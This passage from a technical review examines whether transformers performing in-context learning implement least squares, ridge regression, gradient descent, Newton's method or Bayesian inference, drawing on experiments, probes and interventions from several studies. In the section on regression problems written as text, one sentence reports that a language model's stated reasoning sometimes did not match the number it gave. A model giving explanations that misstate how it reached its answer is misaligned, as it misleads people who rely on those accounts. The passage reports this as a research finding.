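| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The network in this example matches neither OLS nor projected OLS, although its later layers do exact least squares on what they receive.

Freezing the later layers and retraining only the input matrix on prompts from B would not test the second reply. The new matrix can rotate B onto A and then apply the old matrix, so the later layers receive the same kind of input as they did from A. The retrained network would therefore succeed even if its later layers worked only on prompts from A and had nothing to do with least squares.

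Retraining the input matrix on prompts from the full space would be a better test, because no linear map can turn a 20-dimensional problem into a 10-dimensional one without losing information. If the later layers run a general form of least squares, they should be able to solve the larger problem with only a new input matrix. But the error should stay high, however many examples the prompt contains, if those layers can handle only the 10 directions they were trained on. Repeating the retraining with random frozen layers would show how much a new input matrix can reduce the error by itself.

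One could also change the original training so that half of the prompts take all their inputs from A and the other half from B. Training would then cover every direction, but no prompt would combine the two subspaces. One would then test the network on the full space. If it succeeds, the failures that Hill and colleagues observed probably came from directions the input layer had never learned. If it fails, unfamiliar directions can't be the reason, and the network has probably learned separate solutions for A and B instead of one procedure for any inputs.

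Hill and colleagues report neither test. Goddard and colleagues did vary the diversity of the training inputs, and found that generalization went from poor to better, though noisily, as diversity increased. They suggest that the transformers of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz failed because their training inputs were not diverse enough. Hill and colleagues' improvement from training on three input scales is consistent with that explanation. But broader training could help either by teaching the network a more general procedure or by making previously unfamiliar prompts familiar, so a fair test has to leave some combination of inputs out of training.

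## Comparisons in language models trained on text

In every test so far, the researchers chose the task distribution and inputs used to train the transformer, so they could compute the Bayes-optimal prediction and tell familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. Nobody can write down the equivalent distribution for a language model trained on a large collection of text. We can still compare its answers with the predictions of OLS or ridge regression when the prompt contains numbers, but we can't say which ridge penalty would be optimal given its training.

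Gradient descent is also harder to define. In linear regression, it adjusts a weight vector with d entries, but a prompt that asks for the sentiment of film reviews has no such vector. Researchers have instead fine-tuned the language model, running gradient descent on its own weights with the prompt's examples as training data. They then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's answers when it had the same examples in its prompt.

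The comparisons below date from 2022 to 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced even the best ones tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so these results don't support any conclusion about current models.

### From regression models to language models

In "Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent", von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on regression problems, and their construction is exact only for linear attention. The title is easy to misread as a claim about models like GPT.

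Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The weaker one is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger one is that the equivalence holds for any weights produced by training on text and for any well-defined task. Constructions and networks trained on regression support only the weaker hypothesis. Shen and colleagues admit that the stronger one may be too strong, so evidence against it does not rule out an equivalence limited to certain tasks.

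The two kinds of prompt also differ in where the answer comes from. A regression prompt with enough examples contains all the information needed to answer the query, and training directly rewards the network for extracting it. In the translation prompt at the start of the introduction, the French–English pairs show the model which task to perform. The translation itself has to come from what the model learned in training, because no procedure could translate a new French word by fitting only a few pairs.

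An experiment by Min and colleagues suggests that language models often do not learn a task by fitting the labels in their prompts. GPT-3 still did well on language tasks when the labels in its prompt were random, although a model that learned by fitting them should have done badly.

### Attention as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue for a connection with gradient descent in language models themselves. They start from linear attention, whose output for a query vector q is a sum over tokens of vᵢ(kᵢ·q), where kᵢ and vᵢ are the token's key and value vectors. The tokens of the query text contribute W₀q for some matrix W₀, and the tokens of the examples contribute ΔWq, where

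ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Putting examples in the prompt therefore has the same effect on this output as adding ΔW to W₀. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of this form to the weights, Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is the error signal for the input xᵢ. Dai and colleagues call the value vectors "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

The shared form is weak evidence, because any matrix is a sum of such products. For ΔW to be a gradient step, the vectors vᵢ would have to come from the gradient of some loss, as they do in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, but this derivation doesn't require that. The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on the experiments.

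### Agreement with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six text-classification datasets, with up to 32 examples per prompt. To make fine-tuning as similar to in-context learning as they could, they changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, and took one step on each example, in prompt order. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

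| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also makes | 86% | 89% | none |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between the attention weights on the query text | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation between the attention weights on the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | about 0 for random weights |

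A correction is a query that the model gets wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. In-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning, which could explain the high shares in the first row. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all queries correctly with examples in its prompt. It got 91.8% of fine-tuning's corrections right, so it did no better on those queries than on the rest. Fine-tuning was only 73.9% accurate, so the two methods gave different answers to at least 18.8% of the queries.

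The other rows show more similarity than chance, but random changes are a weak baseline. Fine-tuning and in-context learning both improve the model's answers, and any two changes that do so may resemble each other more than either resembles a random one.

Dai and colleagues also used their theory to design a new attention layer. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which averages recent gradients, so they added a weighted average of recent value vectors to the attention output. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But they note that the change also makes attention favor recent tokens, which earlier work had found to help language models, so that preference could explain the improvement without gradient descent.

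### Untrained models as a baseline

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the smaller model and found a problem with the original measurement. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before computing how it changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar. For example, if in-context learning and fine-tuning add independent random vectors to the original output z, each with three times the squared length of z, both new outputs are about twice as long as z, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Scaling the new outputs to length 1 halves their component along z, so both measured changes include the same decrease in that direction. This shared decrease alone gives the changes a cosine of about 1/4, which is higher than either average in the table. Without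 the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They also compared changes in the attention weights instead of the weights themselves, which are similar even before fine-tuning. This lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.27.

Then they ran both procedures on models that can't learn in context because they have had little or no training. One had random weights throughout. Another kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and normalization layers. The next table shows the results averaged over five datasets.

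| Model | Change in attention output | Change in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and normalization only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The untrained model scores as high as the trained one on the similarity of attention output to gradient descent, so this similarity can't be evidence that the model learned a form of gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models generally do at least as well as trained ones, but the trained model has the higher average for attention weights. Most of that gap comes from one dataset, SST5, where the trained model scores 0.31 and the untrained model scores 0.05.

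Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model learns from a prompt, each layer's computation depends only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning a layer's gradient also depends on all later layers. They therefore tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from that prediction's error. On average over six datasets, the similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention output and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. These scores are still low, and they caution that larger gradients in their version might explain the increase.

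This is not evidence against the regression results, because "gradient descent" means something different there. Updating an estimate of a few regression weights in a transformer's activations is much simpler than simulating changes to all of the transformer's own weights.

### Comparing the model's whole output

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples from four classification datasets, updating either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. They compared fine-tuning with in-context learning by counting how many of the ten most probable next tokens were the same under both. As a baseline, they made the same comparison between two in-context prompts that contained the same examples in different orders. The overlap between the two prompts was greater than the overlap between in-context learning and any kind of fine-tuning.

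Fine-tuning also needed far more data than in-context learning. Its accuracy on the four datasets was between 36% and 49% with 8 examples, and between 65% and 75% with 512. Shen and colleagues describe the accuracy with 512 examples as comparable to that of in-context learning with fewer examples.

However, their fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples, compared with one in the earlier study, and they acknowledge that fine-tuning on so few examples tends to overfit. They also found little overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned models with different learning rates and training lengths. Low overlap therefore can't show that two models learned by different algorithms, since these models were all trained by gradient descent.

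They also argue from the weights. Under the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices are much less sparse, which rules out a literal copy of the construction. But changing the coordinates in which a network represents its vectors can make a sparse matrix dense without changing what the network computes.

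### The order of the examples

A simpler test is to shuffle the examples. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients from all the examples before each step, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. The same is true of OLS, ridge and iterative Newton, which use the examples only through the sums S and Xᵀy. If a model's answer changes when we reorder its examples, it can't be running any of these procedures exactly.

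Shen and colleagues put eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news articles, in ten different orders. They measured how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied across the orders, then added up the variation. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B, GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

This is good evidence against full-batch gradient descent, but some kinds of gradient descent depend on order. For example, suppose a one-dimensional regression problem has two contradictory examples, both with x = 1 but with labels 1 and 0. We start from w = 0 and update on one example at a time with a step size of 0.5. If label 1 comes first, w goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If label 0 comes first, w stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. A full-batch step gives 0.5 in either order. Deutch and colleagues make this objection, and note that Dai and colleagues had already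 fine-tuned on one example at a time.

Shen and colleagues tested two order-dependent methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found that they were also less sensitive to example order than in-context learning. But they measured sensitivity only every 20 passes through the examples, and it fell as training went on. Sensitivity might have been much higher after a single pass, which is the closest match to reading a prompt once.

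They also argue that order must matter in any model that reads from left to right, since each token can depend only on earlier ones. This is true of exact outputs, but the effect can be small. The regression transformers of Garg and colleagues also read from left to right, yet their predictions come close to those of OLS, which ignores order, so order can't affect them much. The size of the effect in language models therefore depends on what they learned, not only on their architecture.

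### Testing for Bayesian inference without knowing the prior

We can also test the Bayesian account by reordering the data. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its probability, as with repeated tosses of one coin. De Finetti's theorem says that, under mild conditions, a predictor treats its data as exchangeable if and only if it acts like a Bayesian who assumes the observations are independent draws from some unknown distribution. We can therefore test for this kind of Bayesian inference without knowing the prior.

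Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test the martingale property, a consequence of Bayesian inference. If it holds, the model's prediction stays the same, on average, after the model adds observations it generated itself. These observations contain no new information about the world, so they shouldn't move the prediction in any particular direction.

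Suppose a Bayesian thinks that every bias of a coin is equally likely, and has seen two heads in three tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is 3/5. If the Bayesian generates that toss, it is heads with probability 3/5, which raises the prediction to 4/6, and tails with probability 2/5, which lowers it to 3/6. The average is (3/5)(4/6) + (2/5)(3/6) = 3/5, as required. A predictor that instead moved to 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails would average 0.68, so just generating data would make it more confident of heads on average.

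Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three synthetic problems. The property held when the models generated short sequences, but in some settings their predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way Bayesian inference requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

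The violations rule out a Bayesian predictor that assumes exchangeable data, whatever its prior, but not one that assumes order matters. That assumption is often reasonable for text, since a list of numbers on a web page may be sorted or follow a trend. A model could also pass the test without being Bayesian, because the martingale property is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient.

### Regression problems written as text

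Numerical prompts allow the closest comparison with the regression transformers. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models regression problems as text, with each input and output on its own labelled line. The prompts contained 50 noiseless examples, with inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian and rounded to two decimal places. The researchers compared the models' errors with those of standard regression methods at their default settings. The table gives mean absolute errors over 100 problems with three inputs, only one of which affected the output.

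| Predictor | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The true weights were uniform between 0 and 100, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 40. Rounding the query alone causes an average error of about 0.125, which accounts for nearly all of linear regression's error. Claude 3 Opus was therefore almost as accurate as possible with the rounded inputs.

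Vacareanu and colleagues compare errors rather than predictions, but errors this small also limit how far apart the predictions can be. Claude 3 Opus's predictions differed from linear regression's by at most the sum of their average errors, 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.26, on average. GPT-4's differed by at least 2.14 on average, so it was not doing accurate least squares. We can also rule out ridge with λ = 1 for Claude 3 Opus, because with 50 examples ridge would keep about 50/51 of each weight and have an average error of about 0.8.

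These prompts can't show how Claude 3 Opus reached its answers. Without noise, the best penalty is zero. With 50 examples in three dimensions, the condition number of S is typically about 2, so gradient descent and iterative Newton both converge quickly. A model could even find the one input that matters and divide an output by it. One could separate these possibilities by adding label noise and a direction in which the inputs vary little, then estimating the induced weights.

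Some of the models could also predict nonlinear functions. On Friedman #2, a standard test function, Claude 3 Opus did better than every classical method except linear regression with polynomial features. The language models did poorly when randomly initialized neural networks generated the outputs, though they generally beat simple guesses such as the average of the earlier outputs. A model that can fit several kinds of function may switch between procedures, so matching least squares on linear prompts might reveal only one of them.

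Asking a model to explain its answer doesn't settle which algorithm it runs either. Vacareanu and colleagues found that a model's stated reasoning sometimes didn't match the number it gave.

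## What matching predictions cannot establish

A transformer that has matched a reference learner's predictions in every test so far could still differ from it in three ways, each of which takes different evidence to detect. The two may agree only on the prompts tested. They may agree on every possible prompt but reach their predictions by different steps. Or they may assign different probabilities to the possible tasks but happen to arrive at the same average prediction.

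### Agreement only on the tested prompts

Better prompts can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Hill and colleagues' network, for example, did well until they gave it inputs from directions absent in training, and T-optimal design is a systematic way to find prompts that separate two learners. But the learners' predictions must differ by more than the transformer's approximation error, and for some pairs they barely do.

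Ridge and early-stopped gradient descent are such a pair. No single λ makes them equal at every eigenvalue, but they can be close. The table compares ridge with gradient flow stopped at time T, using λ = 0.53/T, the value that makes them most similar over all eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalue s times T | Fraction kept by ridge | Fraction kept by gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
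| 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 3.3 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The largest difference is about 0.10, so a transformer whose fractions are off by 0.05 could be equally far from both learners. Testing it on more prompts would not help much, because averaging removes errors that vary from prompt to prompt but not a consistent error.

### Candidates that fit any prediction

A claim can also pass every test because it has too many free settings. Suppose someone proposes that a transformer takes one preconditioned gradient step, ŵ = ΓXᵀy, and lets the matrix Γ depend on the prompt. For any weight vector v, and any prompt where Xᵀy is not zero, we can choose

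Γ = v(Xᵀy)ᵀ/‖Xᵀy‖²

and the step returns exactly v. On the small prompt, where Xᵀy = (2, 8), this recipe can produce the absurd estimate (5, −3). Preconditioners are usually symmetric with positive eigenvalues, which rules out (5, −3), but some matrix of that kind still produces every estimate that has a positive dot product with Xᵀy.

The Bayesian account has the same weakness if we can pick a new prior for each prompt, because a prior that puts all its probability on v has v as its posterior mean. A blend of dMMSE and ridge fits any prediction between theirs if its proportions can change with every query. These claims become testable once settings such as the prior and the proportions stay the same on all prompts or follow a rule fixed in advance, like the three-parameter formula of Wurgaft and colleagues.

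### Different steps, identical predictions

Some procedures agree on every prompt, so no choice of inputs, noise or query can separate them. For example, k iterations of Newton's method started from αI give exactly the same prediction as 2^k steps of gradient descent from zero with step size α, as their shrinkage factors implied. Researchers have treated these two methods as competing candidates.

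To prove this, let E = I − αS. A gradient step replaces w with w + α(Xᵀy − Sw), which equals Ew + αXᵀy. Starting from w = 0, the estimate after t steps is therefore P(t)Xᵀy, where

P(t) = α(I + E + E² + … + E^(t−1))

Since αS = I − E, multiplying this sum by S makes all the terms cancel except the first and the last:

S P(t) = I − E^t

Newton's method starts from M = αI, which is P(1). Suppose that M equals P(t) at some iteration. All these matrices are polynomials in S, so we can multiply them in any order, and the next iteration gives

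2M − MSM = P(t)(2I − S P(t)) = P(t)(I + E^t) = P(2t)

The last equality holds because multiplying the t terms of P(t) by E^t produces the next t terms of the sum. Each Newton iteration therefore doubles the number of gradient steps, and after k iterations M equals P(2^k). The proof never inverts S, so it also covers prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. On the small prompt with α = 0.2, the two methods give these estimates:

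| Newton iterations | Gradient steps | Estimate from either method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0.40, 1.60) |
| 1 | 2 | (0.72, 1.92) |
| 2 | 4 | (1.18, 2.00) |
| 3 | 8 | (1.66, 2.00) |

Fu and colleagues start Newton's method from αS instead. The same argument, with E = I − αS², shows that k iterations equal 2^k gradient steps on a different squared error, ‖Xᵀy − Sw‖²/2, which measures how far w is from solving Sw = Xᵀy.

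Only the intermediate steps can distinguish such procedures. Gradient descent computes the estimates after 3, 5, 6 and 7 steps, which Newton's method skips. Gradient descent also needs to store only the examples and its current estimate. To jump from t steps to 2t, as Newton's method does, a procedure has to multiply that estimate by E^t, so it must also store a d × d matrix or an equivalent, such as the transformed copy of each input in GD++.

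### Different posteriors with the same average

A transformer trained on squared error outputs a single number, an estimate of the average label. Aswadi and colleagues give an example in which two different priors lead to the same estimate. One prior is Gaussian, and the other is spike-and-slab, under which each weight is either close to zero (the spike) or drawn from a broad distribution (the slab). The prompt has one example, x = (1, 1) with y = 1, so the two weights must add up to about 1. Under the Gaussian prior, the most likely weights are (0.5, 0.5), which are also the average. Under the spike-and-slab prior, one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but the prompt doesn't favor either weight, so the average is still (0.5, 0.5).

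Both priors therefore predict 0 at the query (1, −1), where the label is the difference between the weights. But the distribution of labels has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior.

Another prompt would separate these two priors by the average weights they give. In an extreme version of the second prior, exactly one weight is nonzero, and its value is drawn from a standard Gaussian. Without noise, after the example x = (1, 0.5) with y = 1, the weights are (1, 0) with probability 0.69 or (0, 2) with probability 0.31. Their average is (0.69, 0.62), whereas the Gaussian prior gives an average of (0.8, 0.4).

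Other differences do not affect predictions on any prompt. With Gaussian weights and noise, the posterior mean depends only on the ratio σ²/τ², so a predictor with both variances set to 1 always makes the same predictions as one with both set to 4. On the small prompt, both estimate the weights as (1, 1.6), but the posterior variances of the two weights are 0.5 and 0.2 in the first case and 2 and 0.8 in the second. If a network outputs only the mean, its predictions cannot show which setting fits it better.

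### Recovering a posterior by generating examples

Aswadi and colleagues therefore trained transformers that output a full probability distribution for each label. They divided the range from −10 to 10 into 256 bins and trained the network to predict the bin. They then applied predictive Monte Carlo, a method that the statisticians Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced in 2020. For linear regression it has five steps:

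1. Start from a prompt with some examples, or from no examples to recover the prior.
2. Draw a new input at random and sample its label from the transformer's predicted distribution.
3. Add the new pair to the prompt and return to step 2, until there are 56 new pairs.
4. Fit OLS to the whole sequence. The fitted weights are one sample from the posterior.
5. Go back to the original prompt and repeat, for 100 samples of a posterior or 3,000 of a prior.

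Aswadi and colleagues trained a small transformer on tosses of coins whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They gave it 32 tosses with 5 heads, let it generate 450 more and recorded the share of heads in the whole sequence. Each generated toss changes the prediction for the next, so one sequence might end up with 10% heads and another with 25%. Over 1,000 sequences, the distribution of these shares closely matched the exact posterior for the coin's probability of heads.

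The method relies on de Finetti's theorem. If the data the transformer generates are exchangeable, each sequence is equivalent to independent draws from one underlying task, and a long enough sequence is enough to identify that task. The method needs only the transformer's predictions, and it can recover more than a single average because these include predictions on the many longer prompts that the transformer generates. A finite sequence identifies the task only approximately. For regression, the final fit uses 64 examples in eight dimensions with a noise variance of 0.25, so each sampled weight has a standard error of about 0.07.

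They applied the method to transformers trained on finite lists of tasks from three families: linear regression, balls and urns, and Markov chains. Each prompt has two exact references. The memorizing posterior assumes that the task is on the training list, and the generalizing posterior assumes that it comes from the distribution from which the list was drawn. In regression, the posterior means are the dMMSE and ridge estimates, respectively. The first three rows of results below are for lists of only 4 or 8 tasks.

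| Result | Linear regression | Balls and urns | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered prior | Matches the training list | Matches the training list | Matches the training list, more loosely |
| Posterior on training tasks | Memorizing | Memorizing | Memorizing, more loosely |
| Posterior on new tasks | Matches neither reference | Memorizing | Memorizing, more loosely |
| List length used to show transient generalization | 32 | 32 | 8 |

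In all three families, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing reference towards the generalizing one as the lists grew longer. The task-diversity threshold therefore appears in the whole posterior, not just its average.

In the balls-and-urns problem, the threshold appeared in the posterior but not in the predictions on the same prompts, possibly because the two measurements used different predictions. The prompts had 16 draws, while the training sequences had 255, and Aswadi and colleagues note that the transformer behaves more like the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. The generated sequences continue to 255 draws, so the recovered posterior also reflects how the transformer predicts later in the sequence. Comparing predictions on longer prompts might also have shown the threshold.

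The method's main limitation is that it relies on exchangeability. The regression and urn data used in training are exchangeable, but a trained transformer only approximates the ideal predictor for that data, and small errors could add up over a long generated sequence. Markov chains need a different version of the assumption, in which the probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and on how many times each transition from one symbol to the next occurs. If the relevant assumption fails, the samples may not be draws from any posterior.

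Weaker conditions would also be enough, but they are hard to check. Aswadi and colleagues review tests on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions for small tables of data. TabPFN failed two of the conditions, and tests of a third were inconclusive because they needed so much computation. One group still found that the resulting uncertainty estimates were about as reliable as they should be.

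Aswadi and colleagues did not check any of these conditions for their own transformers. They argue that a match between the recovered distribution and a known reference shows that the method worked. This is reasonable, but it means the method is most trustworthy when it confirms a candidate researchers already had. For new regression tasks, where the samples matched neither reference, they can't tell whether the transformer has some other posterior or the method failed. Even a perfectly recovered posterior would not show how the transformer computes its predictions, because two procedures with the same predicted distributions would generate the same sequences.

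### Why no list of candidates is complete

The best explanation may also be missing from the list of candidates, and no experiment can rule this out. Any finite set of test prompts has a largest condition number, which adding prompts can raise but not remove. We can define a learner that predicts like OLS up to that number and outputs zero beyond it, and it will pass every test that OLS passes. This learner is contrived, but an iterative method that stops after a fixed number of steps is somewhat similar.

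Akyürek and colleagues found a sign that none of their regression methods fully described their transformer. OLS, ridge and gradient descent all make predictions that are linear in the query. On prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, OLS was the closest candidate, but the transformer's answers were not quite linear when the researchers kept the examples fixed and varied the query. The answers became more linear as the number of examples grew.

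A lower R² on short prompts may reflect only a small departure from linearity. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that a linear function explains, and shorter prompts leave less variation to explain. In eight dimensions, the answers from ordinary least squares have a variance of about 1 after one example and 8 after eight. A nonlinear error with a constant variance of 0.08, or 0.01 per dimension, would give an R² of 0.93 after one example and 0.99 after eight.

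Testing whether a transformer's predictions have a general property, such as linearity in the labels, can rule out more algorithms than comparing the predictions with those of a list of candidates. If the predictions clearly lack the property, the transformer can't be running any algorithm that has it, including algorithms nobody has thought of yet.

### What probes add

To learn about the intermediate steps, we have to look inside the transformer. For four-dimensional problems, Akyürek and colleagues searched its hidden states for Xᵀy and the OLS weights. They froze the transformer and trained a separate model, a probe, to predict one of these quantities from the hidden states in one layer. The probe takes a weighted average of the states at different positions, then applies either a linear map or a small neural network. They trained a new probe for each layer, quantity and number of examples.

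The probes could predict Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the OLS weights from about layer 12. This order fits the reference learners, which all compute Xᵀy before they reach their final weights. The neural-network probes did better than the linear ones, so the transformer seems to store both quantities in a nonlinear form, unlike the paper's constructions.

A probe could succeed by doing the calculation itself. To check for this, Akyürek and colleagues trained a second transformer on a single task, in which every weight is 1. They then gave it ordinary prompts with random weights and trained probes on its hidden states. These probes had much larger errors than the original ones, so the original probes must have relied on something the first transformer had learned.

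The control is fairly weak, however, because the second transformer never needed the labels. Adding up the query's coordinates always gave the right answer, so its hidden states may contain little information about the labels in any form. A better control would be a transformer that has to use the labels but does not need least squares, such as one trained to output the label of the nearest example.

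The probes also do little to distinguish the candidates, since OLS, ridge, gradient descent and iterative Newton all use Xᵀy, and several of them end at the OLS weights. Finding Newton's matrix M or the successive estimates of gradient descent would be more informative.

Xᵀy/n and the OLS weights are also similar on long prompts. With standard Gaussian inputs, Xᵀy/n approaches the true weights as n grows. In four dimensions with 40 noiseless examples, it accounts for 89% of the variance in the weights, so a probe could recover the OLS weights fairly well from a layer that has computed only Xᵀy.

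Finally, the transformer may not use everything a probe can find. One layer could compute the OLS weights and store them where no later layer reads them, while the prediction comes from another part of the network. We can test for this by intervening on the hidden states. If they encode the weights (1, 2), we can change them to encode (3, 2) and see whether the prediction at the query (1, 0) changes from 1 to 3. Akyürek and colleagues only used probes, so their results show that the information is present but not that the prediction depends on it.

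### Separate training runs on the same problem

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, studied a problem small enough to examine in more detail. It has one input variable and an intercept. At a query u, the OLS prediction is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the example inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the labels.

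Dividing by V is the hard part, because linear attention only multiplies and adds. But transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the vector is (V, c, −c, −V) and c is much smaller than V, the standard deviation is about V/√2, so normalization turns c into about √2c/V. Hagiwara shows that a network with two layers and four numbers per token can use this to approximate the whole formula when the prompt is long.

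Hagiwara then trained ten such networks, each with different data and starting weights. The prompts had 50 examples, and the training targets were the OLS predictions. If a network divides by V through layer normalization, the inverse of the standard deviation in its second layer should rise and fall with 1/V from prompt to prompt.

As a follow-up, Hagiwara (2026, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*) added a mask that keeps the query out of the averages and trained ten more networks. The table gives the three most accurate runs of each version.

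| Version | Run | Mean squared error | Correlation with 1/V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 4 | 0.00063 | 0.51 |
| No mask | 1 | 0.00072 | 0.91 |
| No mask | 8 | 0.00074 | 0.10 |
| Mask | 1 | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| Mask | 10 | 0.000090 | 0.46 |
| Mask | 6 | 0.000095 | 0.35 |

Networks with nearly the same error had very different correlations, and the most accurate network without a mask did not clearly follow the construction. Hagiwara suggests that training may produce different types of solver. If so, a finding about one trained transformer may not hold for another with the same architecture, training distribution and accuracy.

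A high correlation with 1/V is weak evidence that the network divides by V itself. With 50 standard Gaussian inputs, V is usually between 0.6 and 1.4, and many functions of V look alike over such a narrow range. A quantity that falls linearly as V rises would have a correlation of 0.96 with 1/V, and 1/√V would have one above 0.99. A low correlation doesn't prove that the network uses a different method either, since the network could do the division somewhere else.

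Hagiwara fitted the output of the first masked run with ten terms, including the three in the OLS formula. Those three had coefficients very close to the correct values of 1, 1 and −1, and the rest were close to zero. This confirms which function the network computes, but other procedures compute nearly the same function. For example, four gradient steps with the best step size had an error of 0.000061, almost the same as the network's 0.000058.

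A construction shows how many layers are enough, not how many are necessary. Hagiwara's argument that two layers are too few for four gradient steps therefore doesn't settle the question, because it relies on a known construction that uses three layers for two steps. Doubling all the inputs would be a more direct test. The best step size for these prompts closes the gap to the right slope in a single step when V = 1, so each step multiplies the gap by 1 − V. If doubling the inputs raises V from 1 to 4, four steps would make the gap 81 times larger, whereas dividing by V would still give the right slope.

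Both studies include a simple intervention. In the first, Hagiwara set all of one network's output weights to zero except one at the query's position, and the network still came close to the OLS line. In the masked network, the corresponding cell supplied the slope, and cells at the other positions supplied a constant correction. These interventions show where the answer leaves the network, but not how the network computed it.

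Another intervention could test the division by holding the standard deviation in the second layer at its average value. If the network divides by V there, its slope would become proportional to C, and its error would rise from about 0.00006 to about 0.04. If the error stayed low, the division would have to happen somewhere else.

### When two explanations pass the same intervention

Even interventions may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behavior, and several algorithms could pass the same kind of intervention test.

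In regression, a network that runs Newton's method from αI produces the estimates that gradient descent reaches after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Replacing everything in one of its layers with what that layer computes on another prompt wouldn't show which method it runs, because the network would then give the other prompt's answer under either method.

Changing only the estimate can distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method. On the small prompt with α = 0.2, four gradient steps and two Newton iterations both estimate the first weight as 1.18, and eight steps and three iterations both estimate it as 1.66. Suppose we add 1 to the estimate of 1.18. The next four gradient steps reduce this change to 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so gradient descent finishes at 2.07. Newton's method computes its next estimate from M, so it still finishes at 1.66. If we instead change M just enough to raise the estimate by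 1, Newton's method finishes at 1.98.
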